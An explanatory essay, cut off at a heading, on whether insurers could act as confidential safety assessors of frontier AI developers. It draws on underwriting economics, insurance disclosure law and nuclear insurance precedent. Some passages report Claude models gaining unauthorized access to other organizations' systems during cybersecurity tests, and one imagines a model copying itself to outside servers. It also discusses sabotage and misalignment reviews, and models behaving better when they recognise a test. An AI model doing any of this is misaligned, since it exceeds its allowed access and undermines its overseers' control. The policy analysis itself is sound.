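# Insurers as confidential assessors of AI developers' safety

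## How does insurance work, and why might it show whether an AI developer is safe?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They say they keep the dangers of this work under control, but outsiders can check very little of this. To settle the matter, outsiders would need information held inside the company about how it trained a model, what the model can do, how the safeguards held up in testing, and who has access to the files. A developer might also release no products, leaving outsiders without even a model to try.

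Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that asking companies to publish more helps but is not enough. Many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company that checks its own work. They propose audits in which independent experts examine the confidential information under secure terms and publish a conclusion. They want these audits to cover a company's internal use of AI as well as its products, since a model can do harm without ever being sold. One weakness they see is that the audited company usually pays the auditor, so they call for other ways to fund audits.

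Insurers could also assess whether AI developers are safe. They already examine companies in private before agreeing to cover them. In this process, called underwriting, the insurer studies a risk, decides whether to accept it, and sets the price and conditions. The insurer also takes money from the company it assesses, but it has to pay when a customer it approved causes an accident, so it loses money if it judges wrongly. How much it loses, and whether it knows enough to judge correctly, depend on how the contract works.

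### The contract and its price

An insurance policy is a promise to pay for certain losses in return for a premium, a fee the policyholder usually pays each year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and an exclusion is a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover, commonly damage from war. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. This kind matters most for AI accidents because many of the possible victims are strangers to the developer.

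*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the core of the price as severity (how much an accident costs) times probability (how often one happens for a given amount of use) times usage (how much the customer uses the technology). Staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would gain from a bigger market for AI insurance, led the report. Suppose an insurer thinks that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. If the insurer covers the whole amount, its expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million a year. A deductible of $50 million would reduce that to $4.5 million. With no deductible but a limit of $100 million, it would be $1 million.

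An insurer would have to charge more than $5 million for the full policy. It has to pay staff and make a profit, and it also needs to charge for uncertainty, because the 1% is a guess. If the true chance could be anything from 0.2% to 3%, the expected loss could be anything from $1 million to $15 million, and a cautious insurer will base its price on a figure near the top of that range.

The insurer must also have the $500 million available if the accident happens in the first year. Insurers therefore hold capital beyond what they expect to pay out, and regulators typically want them to hold enough to survive a year of losses so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. Pooling many policies makes this affordable. On one such policy, the typical swing from year to year (the standard deviation) is about $50 million, ten times the expected loss. On 10,000 of them, if the accidents are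 unrelated, the expected loss is $50 billion and the swing is about $5 billion, a tenth of the expected loss. But there are far fewer than 10,000 frontier developers, and their accidents may well be related. Trout and colleagues want the premium to include a separate charge for the chance that a single cause produces losses at many policyholders at once.

Insurers pass on part of a large risk by buying insurance themselves, called reinsurance. An insurer that keeps $50 million of a $500 million policy and passes the rest to reinsurers bears only a tenth of the potential loss, so it has less reason to assess the developer's safety carefully. The reinsurers must then assess the developer themselves or trust the insurer's assessment.

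Insurers assess each customer's risk partly because of adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to seek cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Imagine two developers that seem identical from outside, one with a 0.5% yearly chance of the $500 million loss and the other with 1.5%. If the insurer charges both the average expected loss, $5 million, the safer developer may well decline, because its own expected loss is only $2.5 million. The insurer then collects $5 million from the riskier developer, whose expected loss is $7.5 million. Competition makes this worse. According to an article on insurance markets from the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, insurers that are slow to sort their customers by risk end up with too much business at inadequate rates, and they either correct the mistake or disappear.

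The other reason is moral hazard, which means that customers have less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A developer that was careful when the underwriter visited may cut its safety budget once it has the policy, and the insurer will find out only if it keeps watching. A deductible helps because the customer still bears part of the loss.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

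Liability law is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they do. It works poorly when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell formally modeled the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment will treat it like a $30,000 one. A power company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can never lose more than its $100 million.

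Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society is best off when the firm chooses x to minimise x + p(x)h. A firm that considers only its own money instead minimises x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of y and h.

For example, a developer worth $5 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer would bear only $50 million of that, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would reduce the expected harm by $250 million a year. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so the developer would reject it.

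Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost at least $500 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would go towards harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is the main argument for making cover compulsory, as several proposals for AI would do. If the developer has to insure the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the safety measure cuts the premium from $500 million to $250 million, which easily justifies its $100 million cost. A smaller requirement gives a weaker incentive. With $10 billion of compulsory cover, the measure would save $50 million in premium plus the original $25 million. That total of $75 million is too little to justify this measure, but it would justify a cheaper one.

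Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that requiring full cover can shut out people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks but who cannot pay the premium in advance. For the developer above, the premium would be a tenth of the company's value every year. The best requirement may therefore be for less cover than the full harm.

This arithmetic assumes that the insurer can observe the safety measure. If it cannot, the premium stays at $500 million whatever the developer does, and the insurer now pays for the accident, so the developer's incentive to adopt the measure drops from an already small $25 million to nothing. Shavell concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory cover may be worse than requiring firms to have more assets. His 1986 paper also suggests that an insurer can easily verify that a safety device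 exists but will struggle to tell how well a power company trains its reactor operators. Much of what makes an AI developer safe or unsafe is presumably similarly hard to verify.

It is debatable how far the biggest AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that the problem is real and that compulsory insurance can reduce it. Trout was surprised to find, however, that it was not the main distortion in AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a sudden $20 billion liability, although smaller developers might not. He puts more weight on the race for market share, on safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and on overconfident founders. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently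 if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. If he is right, a discount on the premium would hardly change their behavior either, so an insurer would need some way to insist on changes. Trout now works for AIUC, but he did this research before he joined and without the company's money.

### Regulation by insurance and its critics

Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers can require their customers to take precautions, and that this makes the world safer. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for it in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Economists had long thought that insurance makes people less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue replied that insurers often know more about preventing accidents than either their customers or the government, and can profit from that knowledge in two ways. An insurer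 that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its price and win customers. It also keeps more of the premiums it has already collected when fewer accidents happen.

The shorter version of their article, published by the Cato Institute, describes the tools insurers use, starting with pricing. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who fit LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit that no single owner would pay for but that an insurer with many customers can capture. Insurers inspect customers to get the facts they need to set such prices. Before selling pollution cover, for example, underwriters send engineers to examine how a company builds its landfills and disposes of its waste. An insurer can also make cover conditional on a safety code stricter than the law, or refuse cover, which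 hurts most where customers, lenders or the law demand proof of insurance. Insurers also pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings.

Insurers use the remaining tool after an accident. Verifying every answer on every application would cost too much, so they trust most answers and review the applications of customers who later make a claim. If a customer misstated something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. In principle, this threat gives even a secretive developer a reason to be honest with its underwriter. The threat is weaker for a judgment-proof firm, which an accident would bankrupt anyway, and refusing to pay leaves victims with less compensation.

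Ben-Shahar and Logue did not claim that insurers always do better than governments, and they conceded that an insurer's financial interests will sometimes differ from society's. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz go much further in a 2022 critique, objecting that most of insurers' work to reduce risk only offsets harm that insurance itself causes. If cover makes a company careless enough to cause ten extra accidents, and the insurer's inspectors then prevent eight, there are still two more accidents than there would have been without insurance. Critics also cite cases, summarised by Trout, in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that each insurer gains when its own customers become safer this year, but insurers as a group need risk to persist, or nobody would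 buy their product.

History doesn't settle whether insurance improves safety, because proponents have a good example in nuclear insurers and critics have one in cyber insurers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits car insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century, but roads, medicine and the law changed over the same years, so the insurers' share is unclear. He argues that insurance can improve safety only where something already makes companies less careful than they should be, and where the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard it creates. He expects the most room for this in rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers, since customers can at least stop buying a bad product. One of his examples, which could happen even at a developer that sells nothing,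 is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

### What proof of insurance would have to mean

If a secretive AI developer announces that it has insurance, the insurer may not have needed to inspect the developer before selling the policy. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall even though insurers struggle to price individual customers, because company size and economic sector predict losses fairly well. An insurer working that way could profit from covering a developer it had never inspected, and its willingness to sell the policy would be no evidence about that developer's safety practices.

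Even if an insurer did look, it might not be able to judge what it saw. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who support the idea, admit in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that good models of the risks from frontier AI are a critical missing component. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC, which is trying to build those models, so they have a commercial reason both to point out the gap and to believe they can close it.

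An insurer's incentive to assess a developer carefully also depends on how much the insurer would actually pay if the developer caused harm. If a developer could cause $50 billion of harm and its policy has a $10 million limit, the insurer would cover at most one five-thousandth of that harm, and it would be sensible to spend very little on the assessment. A higher limit helps only if the insurer has the money to pay it. An insurer that promised the full $50 billion while holding a small fraction of it would itself be judgment-proof, and would have the same reasons to be careless as the developer.

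## How would an underwriter inspect an AI developer in confidence, and what would outsiders learn?

Suppose a frontier developer wants $500 million of liability insurance. It would first hire a broker, who works for the buyer and knows which insurers might take the risk. The broker writes a submission, a file describing the company, its past losses and the cover it wants, and sends it to several insurers. Few of them would insure a single AI company for the full $500 million, so the broker would probably arrange the cover in layers. One insurer might pay the first $25 million of a loss, another the next $25 million, and so on up to $500 million. The underwriter on the first layer usually leads, asking most of the questions and setting terms that the others largely follow, even though its company may have only a twentieth of the total at stake.

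The underwriter would then send a questionnaire. Cyber insurers ask, for example, whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. An insurer of frontier developers might ask which models the company has trained but not released, what staff use them for, and how many people could copy the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The developer would want a confidentiality agreement before answering. These agreements typically let the insurer use the answers only to assess the risk, and they limit which employees, advisers and reinsurers may see them.

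The underwriter then interviews managers and, for some risks, sends engineers to the site. In a factory the engineers check the sprinklers and talk to the people who maintain them. At an AI developer they would talk to the security staff, the people who test models for dangerous abilities, and whoever has the authority to stop a training run. They could also ask for a surprise drill and time how long the company takes to shut a model down.

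If the underwriter is willing to go ahead, the insurer quotes a price, a limit, a deductible and a list of exclusions. It may attach conditions, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights, and give the developer thirty days to comply.

Most commercial policies last a year. English law mostly ends the buyer's duty to volunteer facts once the contract begins, so an insurer that wants to hear about later changes has to include a reporting requirement in the policy. This matters more for AI than for a factory, since a model trained in March may be far more dangerous than anything in the January application. The policy could require the developer to report when a new model passes a stated capability threshold, when staff first use it, or when weights are stolen. Otherwise the insurer might not learn of the new model until it asks questions again at renewal.

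### What the underwriter could check without touching a model

An underwriter could do much of this work with records and interviews alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, took this approach in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees to judge whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work.

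An underwriter could take its list of topics from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has sections on the security of model weights, the monitoring of AI use inside the company, the sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems) in which models run, and the review that a model must pass before staff may use it. The report also covers unreleased models. On its cut-off date, July 15, 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use the company's most capable model. A developer with no products could keep the same records, and an underwriter could ask for the access lists, a sample of the monitoring alerts, and a record of the response to each alert.

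Incident logs contain only what the company has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August, while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An outsider's request for records had led to the discovery of an incident that the company's own search had missed, which is a fair argument for having an underwriter make such requests too.

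Safety evaluations are the main item an underwriter can't judge from records alone. The results won't show whether the test was any good, or whether the model recognized it as a test and behaved better than usual. To check, experts would have to run their own tests, including on unreleased models and on versions without the usual safeguards. Trying the public product is a poor substitute. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve points out that a visible chatbot doesn't show what an AI agent has the authority to do, or which of its actions need approval.

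Cost would limit how much of this insurers do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data. This took a little over half a year of one person's work, or about $260,000 if such an expert costs $500,000 a year, which may be too low. An insurer that covers the first $25 million, and sees a 1% yearly chance of losing all of it, expects to pay out $250,000 a year. Answering a single question as thoroughly as METR did would roughly double its costs. The other insurers could share the bill, but each would rather let the lead insurer pay.

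### What happens if the developer misstates the facts

A company that exaggerates its safety in a blog post may get into trouble with regulators or shareholders. If it does so in an insurance application, it can also lose the cover it has paid for.

Britain's Insurance Act 2015 matters here because large and unusual risks often go to the London market. It requires a business buying insurance to make a "fair presentation of the risk". The buyer must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. What the buyer "ought to know" includes anything a reasonable search would have revealed.

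If the buyer breaks this duty deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can treat the policy as though it never existed, refuse every claim and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If it would have refused the risk, it can cancel the policy but must return the premium. If it would have charged more, it can cut the payment in proportion. A developer that paid $5 million for cover that should have cost $8 million would get five-eighths of its claim, or $312.5 million on a $500 million loss.

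American rules vary by state. California's insurance code lets an insurer cancel a policy if the buyer concealed a material fact, even unintentionally. New York's law protects buyers more, because the insurer must show that it would have refused to make that contract had it known the truth. In 2022, for example, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity for access to its systems, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. Within weeks, the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

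Honest mistakes would cause more argument. If Anthropic had told an insurer at the end of July that it had three such incidents, the answer would have been sincere but wrong, and under the British rule the dispute would be about whether its first search was reasonable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, after failing to notice it earlier. A developer that risks losing its cover over such gaps has a reason to look for them before it signs the policy.

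The duty also covers matters that a company would rather word carefully in public. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But a prudent insurer would surely want the private version, and a buyer with a duty of fair presentation would be unwise to withhold it.

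Much of what developers claim about safety is too vague for an insurer to hold them to. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If this is right, an insurer could never cancel a policy over a developer's statement that it considered the risk very low. It would need statements such as "eleven people can copy the weights" or "we review every high-severity alert within a day". Part of an underwriter's skill would be turning vague claims into specific ones like these.

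Large buyers often weaken the threat of cancellation further by bargaining for clauses that let the insurer cancel only for fraud. An insurer also can't cancel over a fact it already knew, so careful inspection reduces its chances of avoiding a claim later. This gives insurers another reason to put off checking until after an accident, when it's too late to prevent it.

### Why a developer might still hold back

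Lawyers would worry most that a later lawsuit could expose the insurer's findings. In an American case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other side and from outsiders through a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, a defendant must hand over any insurance policy that might cover the judgment, even if nobody asks for it. The defendant doesn't automatically have to hand over the application or the insurer's notes, but a plaintiff can demand those too if they are relevant to the case. Suppose an insurer's engineer had written to warn the developer that its model weights were poorly secured, and thieves then stole them. The victims' lawyers would especially want that letter. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't keep it from them, because a contract between two companies doesn't override a court order, though the judge might limit who could read the trade secrets in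 it.

Privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of a lawsuit, protects only some of what a developer and an insurer share. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential exchanges with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a client who shows them to an outsider usually loses it. After an accident, an insurer that is helping to defend the lawsuit can often invoke an exception for parties with a common legal interest. Courts are much less inclined to see a common interest before the policy is sold, when the two are negotiating a commercial contract. A second rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, and sharing them with a friendly outsider doesn't necessarily end the protection. But an inspector's report would rarely qualify, because an ordinary insurance inspection is not preparation for litigation.

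Still, insurance adds less legal exposure than it might seem, because privilege never covers the underlying facts. A plaintiff could ask about a break-in whether or not the developer had told an insurer. The added risk comes from new documents, such as candid answers and inspectors' criticisms, and from any legal analysis the developer shares.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, citing bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. An American bank can show privileged documents to its federal supervisor without giving up the privilege against anyone else, but an AI developer has no such exemption when it shows such documents to an underwriter.

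A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the developer to explain sensitive matters aloud, show documents on a screen and leave no copies. Trout notes that lawyers already limit the written findings that investigators share after cyberattacks. The lack of a written record undermines the duty of disclosure and makes the developer's answers less trustworthy, because an insurer that wants to cancel a policy has to prove what the applicant told it.

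Proeve reports that policyholders also fear that the insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute over a claim, so they resist sharing it. Insurers have their own reason not to look for weaknesses. While working at a cyber insurance agency, Proeve learned that an insurer that scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it may face a claim for professional negligence, so the safest course was not to know. Proeve adds that weaknesses in AI are harder to define and have no patch.

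Developers may also fear leaks to competitors, since few insurers could take on this kind of risk and rivals would probably deal with the same underwriters. That problem looks manageable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, one team assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company knew the others were taking part. An underwriter who had inspected several developers could also compare them, so it would be much harder for one to pass off lax security as normal for the industry.

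### What outsiders could infer from a policy

After the inspection, the public might learn only that the developer has insurance. How much this should change anyone's view of the developer's safety depends on which developers the insurer turns away.

Say that a developer is safe if its yearly chance of a serious accident is below some agreed level, and that outsiders start out thinking a given developer is as likely to be safe as not. An insurer accepts 80% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 developers, 50 of each kind, it would accept 40 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones. The chance that an insured developer is safe is then 40 out of 60, or 67%. In general, by Bayes' rule,

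P(safe | insured) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the starting probability, a is the share of safe developers that the insurer accepts and b is the share of unsafe ones. If the insurer accepts everybody, a and b are both 1 and the answer stays at 50%.

These figures are invented, and outsiders would have trouble finding the real ones. If they can't tell whether they are dealing with the careful insurer or with one that accepts everybody, and think the two equally likely, the chance that an insured developer is safe falls to 56%. It also falls to 56% if developers can shop around among three careful insurers that judge independently, because 99% of safe developers and 78% of unsafe ones will find at least one that accepts them. Insurers often ask applicants whether anyone else has refused them, but the public never hears the answer.

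A published refusal would be more informative than a published acceptance. The careful insurer turns away 10 safe developers and 30 unsafe ones, so a refused developer has a 25% chance of being safe. In practice, outsiders see only that a company has no insurance, and it may never have applied. If half of each group never applies, the chance that an uninsured developer is safe is 43%, close to outsiders' initial estimate.

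The policy limit would help outsiders judge how carefully the insurer had inspected the developer. For a $10 million policy, an insurer might do little checking and accept 95% of safe developers and 90% of unsafe ones. Acceptance would then raise the chance that a developer is safe from 50% to 51%. With $1 billion of its own money at risk, the insurer might accept 70% of safe developers and 15% of unsafe ones, which would raise the chance to 82%. Outsiders would also need to know how much of the limit the insurer had passed on to reinsurers.

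A list of the policy's exclusions would show outsiders which dangers the insurer had no reason to examine, so they wouldn't read the policy as a judgment of the developer's overall safety. If the policy excludes harm from a model that escapes the company's control, the insurer loses nothing when that happens. It then has no reason to treat developers that guard against escape differently from those that don't, and outsiders learn nothing about that danger from the policy. Even for the harms the policy covers, the insurer cares about what a court would make the developer pay, so it might be willing to cover an unsafe company whose victims would struggle to prove their case.

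Anyone who knew the premium could also infer something about how risky the insurer thinks the developer is. An insurer that charges $2 million a year for a $100 million limit presumably thinks the yearly chance of a total loss is below 2%, unless it is underpricing to win business. But the public seldom sees the premium, and the policy is not traded like a bond, so there is no market price to watch.

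### A reviewer with no money at stake

METR has reviewed Anthropic using material withheld from the public, as an underwriter would, but it stood to lose no money if it judged wrongly. In October 2026 it published its view of Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

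Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

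An insurer that reached the same conclusions might well have sold the policy. The policy would cover a single year, and limited capabilities are as good a reason as strong safeguards to expect no claim in that time. Outsiders would have seen a certificate and might have taken it as praise for the safeguards, while METR's readers learned that the favorable verdict depended on the models' limited capabilities, which would probably change as the models improved.

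Anthropic has since given METR better terms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues complained that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used private information. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October with company equipment. Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), though it can still require some redactions.

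Anthropic redacted heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Few companies would want their insurer to publish such an assessment.

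Cotra explains that the redactions matter because outsiders who see only an overall judgment can't tell whether the evaluators investigated well, and companies can get away with choosing friendly ones. That objection applies even more strongly to an insurance certificate, which comes with no evidence. An insurer could reply that it loses money when it misjudges a risk. Its losses from common accidents would eventually expose bad judgment, but for a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, a careless insurer could look as good as a careful one for decades.

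METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges argues that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. An insurer would be less independent in one respect, because it would rely on premiums from the developer, which could switch insurers at renewal. During the policy year, though, the developer could not revoke the contract at will, and the insurer could penalize it financially for any false answer.

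METR cannot impose such a penalty. If Anthropic misled it, the company would risk embarrassment and perhaps a regulator's attention, but it would not lose $500 million of cover. To combine the two kinds of assessment, a developer could promise its insurer, as a condition of the policy, that everything it told METR was complete and accurate. METR would still publish its reasons as it does now, and a developer that had deceived METR could lose its insurance.

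## How well did insurers judge the safety of nuclear power plants?

Engineers from an industry body inspect each American nuclear power plant and give it a rating that the public never sees. A poor rating can raise the price of the plant's insurance. This arrangement is the closest precedent for an insurer assessing an AI developer in private, and it has existed for more than forty years, long enough to compare some of the insurers' judgments with what happened.

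### How reactors became insurable

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but electric utilities were largely unwilling to build them without affordable insurance. Insurers had no record of accidents to base prices on, and one bad accident could have ruined any of them. Even after pooling their money, they would offer only $60 million of liability cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government agreed to cover a further $500 million at low rates, and victims could not sue a reactor's owner for more than the combined $560 million (Wood 1981, *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*).

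The Act also put the cost of an accident on one set of policies. If a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator's insurance would still pay the victims. Lawyers call this channeling liability. Without it, insurers might have had to pay for the same accident several times, through separate policies for the operator, the reactor's designer and the suppliers. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States still exclude nuclear accidents.

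As more reactors opened, payments from the operators replaced the government's share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, gives the current figures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). The owners of each site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must pay part of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors taking part, these payments could raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, operators can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million a reactor. The operators' liability is limited to the total, a little over $16 billion. Congress has committed to considering further relief for victims but hasn't promised a particular sum.

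The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the operators' payments as the industry insuring itself. An accident at one plant could cost the owner of a single distant reactor $158 million, so each operator has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. The money is there only if the operators can pay. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, looked at plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies aren't automatically responsible for their debts.

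The private insurers risk far less than the harm a reactor could do. Japan's government expects the Fukushima disaster of 2011 to cost well over $100 billion, so a $500 million policy would pay for less than half a percent of such an accident. Trout notes that the insurers' maximum coverage has not grown substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Although they would pay for so little of the harm, the insurers hired engineers rather than leave inspection entirely to the government.

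### Who inspects a plant, and who sees the results

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies that share premiums and losses, provides all private liability cover for American reactors. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers inspect plants to reduce the pool's risk and to gather information for underwriting and pricing. They recommend changes and share their reports with the operator. They also give the plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its base premium.

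The engineers look for anything the pool might have to pay for, not only the risk of a meltdown. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the pools had set out to insure against major accidents but had come to see claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation as an increasingly realistic source of losses. Their inspectors paid close attention to this exposure, and American Nuclear Insurers still lists radiation protection for workers among its engineers' concerns. An AI insurer could likewise end up spending most of its time on copyright claims and bad advice from chatbots, because it expects to pay those claims this year.

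The surcharge is small next to the cost of running a reactor. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 20% surcharge, for example, would be $220,000. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) estimated that replacing the output of a large reactor cost about $6.6 million a week. Even at 1981 prices, $220,000 would replace less than six hours of that output. The paper also noted that liability premiums varied mainly with a reactor's size and with the people and property around it, so a high premium might show only that a plant stood near a city.

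The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). While ANI covers harm to the neighbors, NEIL covers the utilities' own losses, such as damage to the plant. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a reactor after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*, NEIL has its own nuclear engineers, who work with members to prevent losses. If NEIL runs short of money, it can demand ten times the annual premium from every member, though it has never done so.

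Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities set up INPO in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, watch operators at work and question managers. Northwood University's *Free Markets Promoting Nuclear Safety* reports that the teams evaluate each plant every 18 to 24 months and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO shares the rating with the plant's managers and with NEIL, which takes it into account when setting the premium. ANI's engineers do their own inspections but keep in touch with INPO and the NRC to avoid repeating work.

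Losing cover would hurt an operator far more than a surcharge would. A utility that left INPO would lose its NEIL policy, and without that policy it could not meet the NRC's insurance rule. The blogger Jack Devanney makes much the same point when he calls INPO voluntary only in theory.

INPO also works through embarrassment, though only among colleagues. The utilities' chief executives meet every year and hear how one another's plants scored. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success more to the chief executives' involvement and its harsh but private reviews than to federal power, fines or public shame. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that its operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already warned the utility about the plant, with little effect. After the shutdown, it took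 the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The episode, which Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO, shows that a confidential assessor can have real power, but also that managers could ignore this one until a regulator closed their plant.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from any of this. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. Knowing that a plant is insured doesn't help either, since the law requires every plant to have insurance. People who want to compare plants use the NRC's own inspection findings, which are mostly public. A secretive AI developer has no comparable public record, so outsiders would have to rely on its insurer's judgment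 much more than they have ever relied on ANI's.

### Could the insurers tell a safe plant from a dangerous one?

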